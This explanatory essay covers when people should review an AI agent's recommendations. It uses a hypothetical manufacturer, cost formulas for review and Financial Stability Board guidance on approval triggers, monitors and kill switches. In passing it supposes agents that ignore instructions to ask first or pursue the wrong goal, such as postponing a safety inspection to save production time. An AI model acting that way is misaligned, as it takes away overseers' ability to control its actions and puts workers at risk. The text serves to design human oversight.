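# When a person should review an AI agent's recommendations on costs, risks and management reports

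## Which recommendations are at issue and how a person can review them

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, e-mail accounts or payment systems. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent with the goal of keeping a stockroom supplied can look up stock levels, compare suppliers' prices and draft the purchase order. Businesses have adopted agents quickly. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active use of agents, with 29% running pilot projects and 23% past that stage, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

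A recommendation is an action, judgement or figure that an agent has proposed but that has not yet taken effect. A checkpoint is where a recommendation waits for a person to approve, change or reject it. A trigger is a condition that sends a recommendation to a checkpoint, such as a price above a limit or a low confidence score. To escalate a decision is to pass it to a person instead of acting on it. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked firms in October 2026 to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval.

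### Who carries the recommendation out

Companies use the word "recommendation" for two different arrangements. In one, the agent proposes an action and a person carries it out, as when a buyer reads a draft order and sends it. In the other, the agent sends the order itself unless somebody objects within a set time, such as a day. The buyer may see identical text in both cases, but the outcomes differ if the buyer is ill. Under the first arrangement, no order goes out, and the production line may stop for lack of bearings. Under the second, the order goes out unread, and the company would be wrong to say that a person approved it.

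An agent that executes its own actions can also be built to stop if nobody answers its request for approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from an internet infrastructure company that sells tools for building agents, contains sample code for an expense claim. The program checks that the amount is above zero, reports that it is awaiting approval and pauses for up to seven days. If no answer comes, it reports an escalation to a manager and stops with an error, so the payment step never runs. A second sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. As a supplier's demonstration, the code is evidence that such a checkpoint is easy to build, but not that the person reviewing a false claim would notice it was false.

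Taking no action when a reviewer doesn't respond is sometimes unsafe. If an agent proposes shutting down an overheating machine and no one answers, the machine keeps running. Someone has to decide, for each kind of recommendation, what should happen if the reviewer doesn't respond.

### A manufacturer and its four recommendations

A hypothetical company makes metal parts, and its AI agent can read its stock records, maintenance logs, personnel files and ledger. In one morning, the agent recommends ordering bearings from a supplier, postponing the inspection of a stamping press whose sensor readings look normal, and inviting the job applicants it ranked highest based on the company's past hiring. It also reports that gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making the goods, has fallen from 31% to 28%.

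| Recommendation | Takes effect when | What could be wrong | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order parts | the supplier accepts the order | quantity, price or choice of supplier | the company |
| Postpone the inspection of a press | the press runs past its inspection date | wear that the sensors do not measure | the press operators, then the company |
| Rank job applicants | the recruiter drops the lower names | past hiring favoured one group | applicants, who may never learn of it |
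| Report a change in gross margin | a manager relies on the figure | a cost counted twice, or a false explanation | whoever the manager's decision affects |

The order and the postponed inspection are recommendations with financial or safety consequences, and any harm follows directly from carrying them out. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft since replaced by a final version, notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. An order that looks ordinary may rest on an early misreading of the stock records, in which the agent mistook boxes of bearings for single bearings. The order has a price, so the company can see roughly how much it could lose. The records show the postponement as a saving of a few hours of production, but they don't show the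 risk that an operator's hand could be crushed.

Applicant rankings are among the recommendations that may rest on biased data, and their harm builds up differently. Suppose the company hired few women as machine operators in the past. A system that learns from those decisions may rank female applicants lower. The company then hires few women again, which adds more cases of the same pattern to next year's data. The Financial Stability Board describes this loop in general terms, with biased outcomes generating new data that influence future decisions. Any single ranking can look reasonable, and the company never observes how the people it turned away would have performed, so experience does little to correct the mistake.

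The margin figure is the kind of analysis that goes into management reports. It does no damage until somebody acts on it. Suppose revenue was €10 million and direct costs were €6.9 million, for a margin of 31%, the same as the quarter before. If the agent counts a €0.3 million freight bill twice, costs come to €7.2 million and the margin to 28%. The subtraction is correct and the explanation may read well. A manager might then raise prices or drop a product line because of a fall that never happened, and by that stage nobody is checking the agent's work.

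Written analysis is even harder to check than a number such as a margin, which a person can at least check against a ledger. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a financial institution that uses a language model to summarise prospectuses and has no "ground truth" to compare the summaries with. The institution decides that a person must review every summary before it circulates internally.

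### Five forms of human involvement

The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins, which may explain why people use it so loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses are used as training data. An expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, published on the European Commission's website, name three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Later authors distinguish these approaches in different ways.

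Baum and Laux draw the sharpest distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their taxonomy. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without them, and on the loop if the process runs by itself but they can prevent, modify or override the result. If an agent orders the bearings unless somebody objects, the person who can object is on the loop, even if the company's policy document calls the arrangement something else.

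By a human in the loop, most people mean someone who approves a recommendation before it takes effect. This approval can stop a single wrong recommendation even when nobody could undo the result, which no later check can do. It cannot catch a recommendation that the agent fails to make. If the agent overlooks the wear on the press and proposes nothing, the reviewer has no recommendation to assess.

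How well a person can review a recommendation also depends on what they are shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of one step. Similarly, a buyer who approves "restock bearings" has not checked the quantity. Cloudflare's advice to show the approver every argument of the action solves this problem for the order but does little for the ranking, where the problem comes from years of old decisions.

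The reviewer also needs the right expertise. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, who work for the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, argue in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a company should decide what the review is for before it picks the reviewer. Checking accuracy requires someone who knows the subject, and checking legal compliance requires someone who knows the rules. They would also reserve human approval for consequential decisions. For example, a chatbot that approves a reimbursement may need a person to review it, but one that helps a customer find a form does not. The manufacturer's buyer can presumably judge the order well but can't judge the ranking.

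Nearly all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described approval as the current default, and many expected a move towards monitoring. One interviewee wanted AI systems in the energy industry to start with people in the loop and be gradually given more freedom as confidence in them grew. This plan is reasonable if the confidence is based on measured errors, but confidence could also grow because nobody has found the errors yet.

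Monitoring with the power to intervene, also called human on the loop, lets the agent work at its own speed while a person watches and can step in. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a chatbot that handles routine inquiries alone and alerts a person when it detects that a customer is frustrated. Monitoring suits errors that unfold over time. For example, a supervisor who sees the agent place the same order for the third time can stop it before it repeats the order again, often with a "kill switch" that stops the whole system.

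However, the first orders have gone out by then. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening, and all three have to happen before the effect does if monitoring is to prevent harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people's vigilance decays, citing Parasuraman and Riley (1997), and that the monitor needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one. The postponed inspection produces no such signal, because a press that is overdue for inspection looks the same as any other running press.

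Setting limits in advance is the part of human-in-command oversight that most directly affects individual recommendations. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes the person in command as the ultimate authority over the system, even when it operates autonomously. In practice, that person decides what the agent may do. For example, they can bar it from placing orders above a certain value, accessing the payment system or changing a safety schedule. A limit built into the software works even when nobody is paying attention. However, it does not prevent errors within the limit, so the agent could still place a hundred wrong orders that are each just below the maximum value.

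Limits also go out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board's final report that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A limit written for an agent that can only read the ledger may be useless once the agent can also post entries.

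Sample review means checking a random share of recommendations, whatever their value, to estimate the error rate. Suppose a company's agents make 8,000 proposals in a day and a reviewer reads 2% of them, or 160. If 5% of all proposals are wrong, the sample should contain about eight errors, enough for a rough estimate. When agents rank applicants, a sample can also reveal a pattern that no single case shows, provided the company records the applicants' group and the outcome. But sample review protects future decisions much better than current ones. If one of the 8,000 proposals is a ruinous order, the sample has a one in 50 chance of including it, and if the review happens after orders are sent, the supplier already has it.

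People affected by a recommendation can appeal against it, and they have a motive to look closely and facts that the company lacks. A rejected job applicant, for example, knows that she has ten years' experience on presses, which the agent failed to read from her CV. The Financial Stability Board calls the ability to appeal "contestability" and gives the example of customers who appeal against loan denials they suspect are biased.

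An appeal can reverse a decision but can't restore the weeks the applicant lost in the meantime, and she can appeal only if she knows there is something to contest. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore calls for notice to affected people as well as a way to contest the outcome. Even with notice, an applicant sees only her own rejection, not the pattern across all rejections. When the gross margin is wrong, there is usually nobody to appeal. If a product line closes because of the wrong figure, its employees are unlikely to think of asking about a freight bill.

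### Why reviewing everything fails

Requiring approval is the only reliable way to have a person check each recommendation before it takes effect, so a cautious company might want a person to approve them all. Suppose the manufacturer runs 50 agents and each makes 20 proposals an hour, for a total of 1,000. At two minutes each, reviewing an hour's proposals takes 2,000 minutes, or 33.3 hours. The company would need about 33 people reviewing proposals full time without breaks.

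If it employs five, each proposal gets 18 seconds. The reviewers will approve nearly everything, partly because they lack time and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may also take the blame for errors they had no chance of finding. *AI and Human Oversight* cites a similar warning from medicine, where this position is called a "moral crumple zone".

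The two-minute figure is optimistic. It may be enough for a parts order, but tracing the margin back to the doubled freight bill could take an hour. A person also can't find what is wrong with the rankings as a whole by reviewing only one, however long they spend on it.

A trigger reduces the load, but by less if the cases it selects take longer to review. If it selects 5% of proposals, 50 an hour reach a person, and at two minutes each the company needs fewer than two reviewers. If the selected cases are the difficult ones and need 20 minutes each, the company is back to needing almost 17. Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much a wrong recommendation costs and how often the reviewer notices.

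This leaves two questions to ask of any rule, experiment or incident record on the subject. The first is whether the trigger picks the right cases. A limit of €10,000 would hold a routine bulk order of bearings for review but let the postponed inspection, the ranking and the margin figure through, because none of them has a price. The second is whether the reviewer can find the error. A finance manager who receives the 28% figure without the ledger entries behind it can approve or reject it, but has no way to discover the freight bill.

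## Calculating when a review is worth its cost

Long before AI agents existed, engineers working on pattern recognition had to decide when a program should hand a case to a person. A pattern recognition program assigns each input to a class, for example by labelling a photograph as a cat or a dog. If it has to label every photograph, it will get many of the blurred ones wrong. Its designer can instead let it reject an input, which means giving no answer and leaving the case to a person or a slower program.

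Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a program should reject an input instead of answering. It should reject when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold, which depends only on the cost of a rejection relative to that of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works out the threshold for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the program should answer only when one class has a probability above 0.8. At 0.75, answering costs 0.25 on average, which is more than the 0.2 for rejecting. The program answers at both 0.88 and 0.96, so a company that uses such a rule doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as it knows which side of the threshold each case falls on.

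### The threshold for an agent

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to agents built on language models. Their agent predicts a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either acts on its prediction or escalates to a person. Escalating always costs c, the price of the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and L if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the agent is right, acting costs (1 − p)·L on average. Escalating is cheaper when c is less than this, which rearranges to:

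p < 1 − c/L

If a review costs $15 and a wrong order costs $750, c/L is 2%, so the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 98% likely to be right. If a wrong order costs only $60, c/L is 25% and the threshold falls to 75%. Any other threshold costs more on average, because the agent would then choose the more expensive option in some cases.

The result rests on several assumptions, including that the agent is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost. If the agent overstates its chances by five percentage points, it will act on orders that it reports as 98% safe but gets right only 93% of the time. Each of these orders costs $52.50 on average (7% of $750), when asking would have cost $15. An agent that understates its chances wastes reviewers' time. In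 experiments on eight language models, the researchers found biases in both directions.

They also assume that c and L are known and fixed, and that the person is always right. In their experiments, the person is right by definition, because the agent's task is to predict what people decided. But a buyer who checks how many bearings the factory needs can miscount too.

Two earlier papers also raised the problem of calibration. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The paper proposes limiting the share of rejected cases instead. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* also found that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and it proposes a separate threshold for each class.

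Separate thresholds also make sense because opposite mistakes rarely do equal harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. The paper assigns illustrative costs of 1 to a review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to review if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only if it exceeds 33%. Similarly, an unnecessary inspection of the manufacturer's press wastes a few hours, but an operator can lose a hand if an inspection is wrongly postponed, so 95% confidence may be plenty for recommending the inspection and far too little for postponing it.

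### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Accounting for an imperfect reviewer requires a few more quantities. Let q be the error rate, the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. The reviewer also rejects a share f of the correct recommendations by mistake, and each false rejection costs B, for instance because parts arrive late.

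Without review, the average cost of a recommendation is q·L. With review, the company pays c every time, still loses L on the errors that the reviewer misses, and loses B on the false rejections:

c + q·(1 − d)·L + (1 − q)·f·B

Review is worth its cost if this sum is smaller than q·L, which simplifies to:

q·d·L > c + (1 − q)·f·B

The left side is the loss that review prevents. The right side is the cost of review, including the harm that the reviewer does.

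The manufacturer buys its bearings from an American supplier, so these figures are in dollars. Suppose 2% of the agent's orders are wrong and the buyer catches 60% of those. Each review costs $15 in the buyer's time. The buyer also rejects 2% of the correct orders, and each false rejection costs $100. This adds an average of $1.96 to each review (98% × 2% × $100), for a total of $16.96. A review stops a wrong order in 1.2% of cases (2% × 60%), so it is worth its cost only if a wrong order would lose the company more than about $1,413 ($16.96 ÷ 1.2%). With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would be $750 ($15 ÷ 2%). An order that would lose $1,000 if wrong is above the $750 threshold, but the company would do better to approve it without review.

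This loss can be smaller or larger than the price of the order. A mistaken $10,000 order for standard bearings might cost the company $200 if the supplier takes them back, while a $300 seal of the wrong size can stop a production line.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It uses a single number for the reviewer's errors, the probability r that a field is still wrong after review. Review is worth its cost if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L. If the software misreads 0.5% of amounts, and 1% are wrong after a clerk reviews them, review does harm however large L is. Errors could increase in this way if the clerk changes amounts that were right.

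In their river study, Yu and colleagues calculated how accurate a reviewer must be to improve overall accuracy. The model was right in 93.05% of the cases that their rule sent to review, so a reviewer who was right less often than that would lower overall accuracy. In their simulations, accuracy fell from 92.7% without review to 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time.

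Less accurate decisions can still cost less. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time and the rule allowed for this, accuracy fell to 84.2%, but the average daily cost was 1.563, compared with the roughly 2.6 that the study's figures imply for no review. The reviewers made more mistakes than the model but caught some of the warm days it missed, which cost 100 each. The reviewers were simulated, and they were as likely to err on easy cases as on hard ones. Real people probably err more on hard cases, which are the ones a trigger is supposed to select for review.

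The river study also tested a fully automatic alternative to review, a rule that weighed the costs and so predicted a warm day more readily. Its cost was 0.596 a day, compared with 0.567 for the study's own review policy and 0.416 for Chow's rule, the lowest of those tested. For the manufacturer, an equivalent would be an agent that orders the smaller quantity whenever the stock records are unclear. That might provide part of the benefit of a checkpoint without using any of the buyer's time.

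The detection rate d applies only to cases that reach the reviewer. If a trigger selects the cases, the share of errors that the company stops is the share that the trigger selects multiplied by d. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the American food assistance programme SNAP, sets both rates at 80% for the types of error that the AI can detect, so together they correct 64% of those errors. When only flagged cases were reviewed, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with a reviewer success rate of 60%, and 21 did with a rate of 100%. Varying the AI's detection rate over the same range also gave 17 and 21, so improving the trigger and improving the reviewer had about the same effect. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in cases that the AI did not flag, raised all of these counts to at least 24.

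### Mistakes that someone can undo

L depends on what happens after a wrong recommendation takes effect. Somebody may notice it in time and undo it, which usually costs much less than the full damage. If u is the share of wrong recommendations that someone undoes in time, then:

L = u·(cost of undoing) + (1 − u)·(full damage)

Suppose a wrong order costs $50 to cancel before the supplier ships it and causes $5,000 in damage afterwards. If the storekeeper notices 90% of wrong orders in time, L is $545, well below the break-even loss of $1,413, so the company shouldn't review these orders. If the storekeeper notices only 60%, L is $2,030 and review is worth its cost. The threshold is about 72%. A company could therefore negotiate a longer cancellation period with its supplier instead of adding a checkpoint, provided that somebody uses the extra time to check the orders.

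The formula overstates the value of review if the buyer and the storekeeper catch the same errors. Both are likely to notice an order for 10,000 bearings instead of 100, but may miss an order for 120. If the buyer catches only errors that the storekeeper would have cancelled for $50 anyway, each catch saves $50 instead of $2,030, and the review never pays for itself. L should be the average loss from the errors that this reviewer would stop.

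A manager who postpones the inspection of a press can reverse that decision at any time, but may have no reason to, because a worn press may show no sign of wear until it fails. Suppose that one postponement in 200 is wrong because the press has wear that the sensors do not measure. In 95% of these cases, the next inspection finds the wear and the delay adds $2,000 to the repair bill. In the other 5%, the press fails first and injures an operator, at a cost of $2 million. L is then $101,900. If an engineer's review costs $60 and catches 30% of the wrong postponements, it prevents about $153 of loss on average and is worth doing, ignoring false rejections.

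If the press fails first in 1% of these cases instead of 5%, L drops to $21,980 and the review prevents about $33 in losses, so it is no longer worth its $60 cost.

### Rare, very large losses

The decision to review depends on whether the figure is 5% or 1%, and the manufacturer has no way of telling which. If it postpones 100 inspections a year, it should expect one injury every 40 years at 5% and one every 200 years at 1%. Ten years without an accident would be unsurprising in either case, and the company could not learn the correct figure from its own records even over a working lifetime.

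The average also describes the possible outcomes poorly, because the loss is either $2,000 or $2 million, never $101,900. Minimising the average makes sense for thousands of small orders, because the company's yearly losses will come out near it. But a company that goes bankrupt after one accident can't offset the loss against good years, and the hours of production it saved don't compensate the operator.

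Lonkar shows how an average score can hide such a failure. One program might read every description on an invoice correctly and every amount incorrectly, while another reads 80% of both correctly. If amounts make up 10% of the score, the first program scores 90% and the second 80%, although nobody could use the first to pay a bill. Lonkar therefore recommends setting a maximum error rate for each critical item, such as amounts, currencies and account numbers, and rejecting any program that exceeds one, whatever its overall score. The programs that pass can then be ranked by average score.

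Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, applies the idea to individual decisions. Sarker defines risk as impact, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by one minus confidence. In the worked example, a decision can go ahead without a person only if its risk is at most 0.10 and its impact is at most 0.75, among other conditions. A decision with an impact of 0.8 and a confidence of 90% has a risk of 0.08, which is within the risk limit, but it still goes to a person because its impact exceeds the impact limit, which applies at any level of confidence.

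Sarker used a simulation to compare these rules with a policy based only on the model's confidence. Each automated about 44% of decisions. The combined rules reduced high-impact errors from 11.89 to 2.46 per 1,000 decisions and expected harm by about 38%. This is limited evidence for the rules because the simulation generates errors from the same quantities they use, such as conflicts between sources, which gives them information that no company has about its own agent. The simulation also does not model what reviewers do with the cases they receive.

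People can apply a fixed limit without knowing q or L exactly, but it does not increase d. If the engineer sees only the sensor readings that the agent saw, d is close to zero, and sending every postponement to the engineer adds little protection. A better limit would forbid the agent from moving an inspection past its due date unless somebody has physically examined the press.

### Too little reviewer time

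The cost test may select more cases than the reviewers can handle. Yu and colleagues prove that a company that can review only k cases should choose the k with the largest expected saving, and stop early if the expected saving reaches zero. Each further review is expected to save no more than the one before it.

Suppose an agent makes 400 recommendations in a day and the company has 800 minutes of reviewer time. Reviewers can spend two minutes on every recommendation or 20 minutes on each of 40. Suppose also that a two-minute review catches 20% of errors, a 20-minute review catches 80%, and the 40 recommendations with the highest expected loss account for 30% of the day's total expected loss. Reviewing only those 40 would prevent 24% of the total (80% of 30%), while reviewing all 400 would prevent 20%.

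The advantage is modest and depends on how concentrated the loss is. If the top 40 cases accounted for less than 25% of the total loss, the quick look at every case would prevent more of it. Either way, about three-quarters of the expected loss remains, which is an argument for more reviewers or a better agent.

When some reviews take longer than others, the company should compare savings per minute. A 20-minute review that saves $100 saves $5 a minute, while a two-minute review that saves $30 saves $15 a minute, so the company should do the shorter one first. Lonkar would treat the available hours as a fixed constraint, alongside the limits on critical errors. If no threshold meets both constraints, the system isn't fit to run on its own, and the company must not relax the threshold after seeing the test results.

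A busy reviewer's time is worth more than their wage, because everything else in the queue waits while they work. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) account for this in a mathematical model of a team that checks AI drafts. In their model, a reviewer should open a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κ·K), where θ is the cost of holding up the queue, κ measures how quickly checking removes the risk, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. The reviewer should then keep checking until the remaining chance of error falls to that threshold.

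When the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold. In one of their examples, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common. Reviewers would check a draft with a 25% chance of error under the first threshold but not under the second. Reviewers who skip that draft are following the cheapest policy available to them given the queue, not being careless. But a company therefore can't rely on them to become stricter at the end of a quarter, when the work is heavier and riskier, and has to add reviewers or slow down the agent.

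The same model shows why average handling times can mislead. In a simulated example, tasks took 0.85 hours of human attention with AI and one hour without it, but reviewers missed a few of the AI's errors, which later took a long time to repair. At low and moderate workloads, these repairs made the average wait longer than it would have been without AI, so L should include repair time.

Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people whose accuracy first improves with practice and then declines as work accumulates, so each case affects how well they handle the next. Suppose the company in the 40-case example reviews ten more cases, raising the share of expected loss under review from 30% to 34%. If the extra work lowers detection from 80% to 65%, the share of loss stopped falls from 24% to about 22%. Ranking cases by expected saving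 is then no longer exactly right, because the saving from one review depends on how many others there are.

### Errors with a common cause

An agent's mistakes often have a single cause, such as mistaking boxes of bearings for single bearings, and then they occur together. The calculation so far has treated each wrong order as independent of the others.

Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that the agent misreads a supplier's units, making all 300 of that month's orders from the supplier wrong, at $500 each. Reviewing one order costs $16.96 and has a 60% chance of finding the mistake. It prevents an average loss of $6 on that order (2% × 60% × $500), so it isn't worth its cost if the buyer counts only that order. Checking once a month how the agent reads the supplier's units costs $150 and has the same 60% chance of finding the mistake, but it prevents an average loss of $1,800 across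 the 300 orders, 12 times its cost.

The rule still needs checking, however many orders the buyer reads. A careful buyer needs only a few orders to discover the problem if the order form shows the unit, but can miss the same mistake 300 times if it doesn't. Mistakes in the ranking of job applicants also share a cause, which is the company's past hiring. To find it, the company has to examine the ranking method and its results across many applicants.

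### Why sample review is necessary

A company can't work out q or d from an ordinary checkpoint. If the buyer sees only the orders with large potential losses, the company learns nothing about the error rate among the rest. The buyer's records show which orders were rejected, but not which of the approved orders were wrong.

A company can estimate q from sample review, provided that somebody checks each sampled order thoroughly, perhaps by counting the stock. To estimate d, somebody has to check a sample of the orders that the buyer approved, or plant errors and count how many the buyer finds. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting a single wrong figure in some drafts, such as a number from another company or one with transposed digits. A reviewer that could look up only one line caught about a third of the errors. That result applies to one AI model and one task,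 but a company could use the same method on its own staff.

Lonkar recommends recording four outcomes: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes something that was right, or passes on a case that remains unclear. The company needs these records, along with the time each review takes, to calculate d, f and c.

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n independent cases are all correct is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% confident that q is below some limit, a reviewer needs enough correct cases that this chance is at most 5% when q equals the limit. A limit of 2% requires 149 correct cases, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 2,995. The reviewer in the earlier example, who reads 160 proposals a day, would need 19 days without an error to meet the 0.1% limit. Lonkar warns that even this can be too few, because invoices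 from one supplier's template tend to be right or wrong together. A hundred such invoices may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

A $15 check on an order that could lose $200 fails the cost test, but it helps the company set the right threshold for all its other orders. Suppose the company believes that q is 2% when it is actually 5%. The break-even loss is then about $563, not $1,413, and the company should have been reviewing the orders with potential losses between those two figures.

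### What if nobody knows the numbers?

Companies rarely know q, d or L, so the formula makes a guess look more precise than it is. How much this matters depends on how much the result changes when the guesses are wrong. The table varies the figures in the parts order and keeps everything else the same.

| Change to the parts order | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None (q = 2%, d = 60%) | $1,413 |
| q = 1% | $2,830 |
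| q = 4% | $705 |
| d = 30% | $2,827 |
| d = 90% | $942 |
| f = 10% | $2,067 |
| c = $45 | $3,913 |
| q = 1% and d = 30% | $5,660 |
| q = 4% and d = 90% | $470 |

Halving the error rate or the detection rate roughly doubles the break-even loss. If both rates are uncertain, the break-even loss could be anywhere from $470 to $5,660, but many orders fall outside that range. If a wrong order would cost $20,000, review is worth its cost even when only one order in 700 is wrong. At $100 per wrong order, more than a quarter of all orders would have to be wrong to justify review.

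Inside the range, a wrong choice costs little. For an order with a loss of $2,000, a review gains about $7 on average if q is 2% and wastes about $5 if q is 1%. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the cost of a missed warm day. When a missed day cost as much as five reviews, their policy cost slightly more than no review (0.275 a day against 0.268). When it cost as much as ten, the policy cost 19.2% less, and at 100 it cost 78.4% less. Better predictions of error may not help much either, since their method identified likely errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did but still cost more than Chow's rule.

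So the objection is weak for parts orders, where the company can begin with rough figures and correct them by sampling. It is much stronger for the postponed inspection, where the answer depends on how often an event occurs that the company may never observe, and a fixed limit is the safer choice. For the margin figure, L depends on how a manager later uses it, and for the applicant ranking, most of the loss falls on people outside the company. Lonkar advises using sums of money only where there is evidence for them, and otherwise sorting errors into classes of severity. A company could then require review for the most severe class without estimating what a mistake in it would cost.

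## What regulators, standard setters and suppliers ask for

A company deciding where to place its checkpoints can consult laws, official guidance and suppliers' advice. These show what authorities and suppliers expect, but they are weak evidence of what works, because their writers seldom measure how many errors a reviewer stops. Suppliers' advice is also voluntary, while a company that breaks a law such as the EU's data protection law can face a heavy fine.

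### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final reports

The Financial Stability Board, which cannot issue binding rules, published a draft of its AI practices in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The draft describes its 12 practices as a "menu" that banks, insurers and other financial firms can adapt to their size and to the importance of each use of AI. Under the tenth practice, firms choose human oversight to suit the materiality of a use (how much depends on it), its risk, and the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

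The draft counts oversight as meaningful only if the person has the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The manufacturer's buyer may know bearings well and have the power to reject an order, yet approve everything because the company rewards buyers for the number of orders they process. The draft therefore recommends rewarding the quality of oversight decisions. It also recommends that the people who built a system should not monitor it after launch.

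The draft uses the terms for oversight differently from Baum and Laux. It defines human-in-the-loop as a person approving every decision, and describes this as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. Human-on-the-loop means that a person steps in periodically or only when necessary, for example when the AI reports low confidence. But if an agent stops and waits for an answer whenever its confidence is low, Baum and Laux would call that human-in-the-loop for those cases. A bank that reports having people "on the loop" may therefore have checkpoints where the agent waits for a person, or may only have someone monitoring it.

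The draft also describes "AI-in-the-loop", in which a second AI system monitors the first and alerts people to problems. The Financial Stability Board expects that firms may need this as they add more uses of AI. It would save reviewers time but, as with any trigger, they would see only the errors the second system flags.

The draft recommends listing the actions that an agent must never take and those that need a person's approval. The second list should include high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope. For payments, the draft adds that a firm can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, and can keep the agent out of the payment system altogether, so that a person has to carry out each payment. Keeping the agent out of the system works even if the agent ignores an instruction to ask first.

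The firm should also keep a record of the agent's intermediate steps, including its reasoning, the tools and data it used, and what it counted as success. If the manufacturer's record shows that the agent counted the press inspection as a success because it saved three hours of production, an engineer could see that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Someone has to read the record, though, and a single task can run to hundreds of steps.

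### How to recognise a rubber stamp

The draft recommends investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and people who override the agent so often that it may be pursuing the wrong aims.

Approval rates alone are hard to interpret. The buyer in the earlier calculation catches 60% of wrong orders and mistakenly rejects 2% of correct ones. If 2% of orders are wrong, this buyer approves about 97% of all orders and has a one-in-five chance of approving 50 in a row. A colleague who approves every order without reading it would also approve 50 in a row, so after such a run the company can't be confident which of the two reviewed the orders.

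A firm could tell the two buyers apart sooner by planting errors. Out of ten, the careful buyer should catch about six and the other none. The draft asks firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, but lets them choose the method.

### What changed in October

The final report puts more weight on deciding in advance when an agent has to ask. It calls for risk-based triggers and, according to CNA, describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the triggers as specific conditions under which approval is required. For the manufacturer, "the agent must ask an engineer before it moves any inspection date" would be a trigger, unlike "engineers supervise maintenance planning", because a programmer can build the first rule into the software and an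 auditor can check whether the agent obeyed it.

One reason for such triggers is speed. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the draft's warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* adds that watching agents' decisions in real time becomes impractical as more agents are used. If nobody can watch every step, the agent has to stop by itself at the important ones.

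The final report also drops the draft's idea that firms should adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It instead warns, as quoted by PYMNTS, that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees has some appeal, since companies already limit what a new buyer may spend and raise the limit as the buyer gains experience, but that limit relies on an understanding that companies take for granted in people. For example, a new buyer told to cut maintenance costs will usually understand that this doesn't include skipping safety inspections.

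A good record is also weaker evidence for an agent than for an employee, because an agent may behave differently after its supplier updates the underlying model. The draft tells firms to check how much human oversight an outside supplier provides when it releases a new version. A company that raises an agent's spending limit because of its good record should therefore lower the limit again after an update, until a sample review shows that the error rate hasn't risen.

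### Who should choose the limit?

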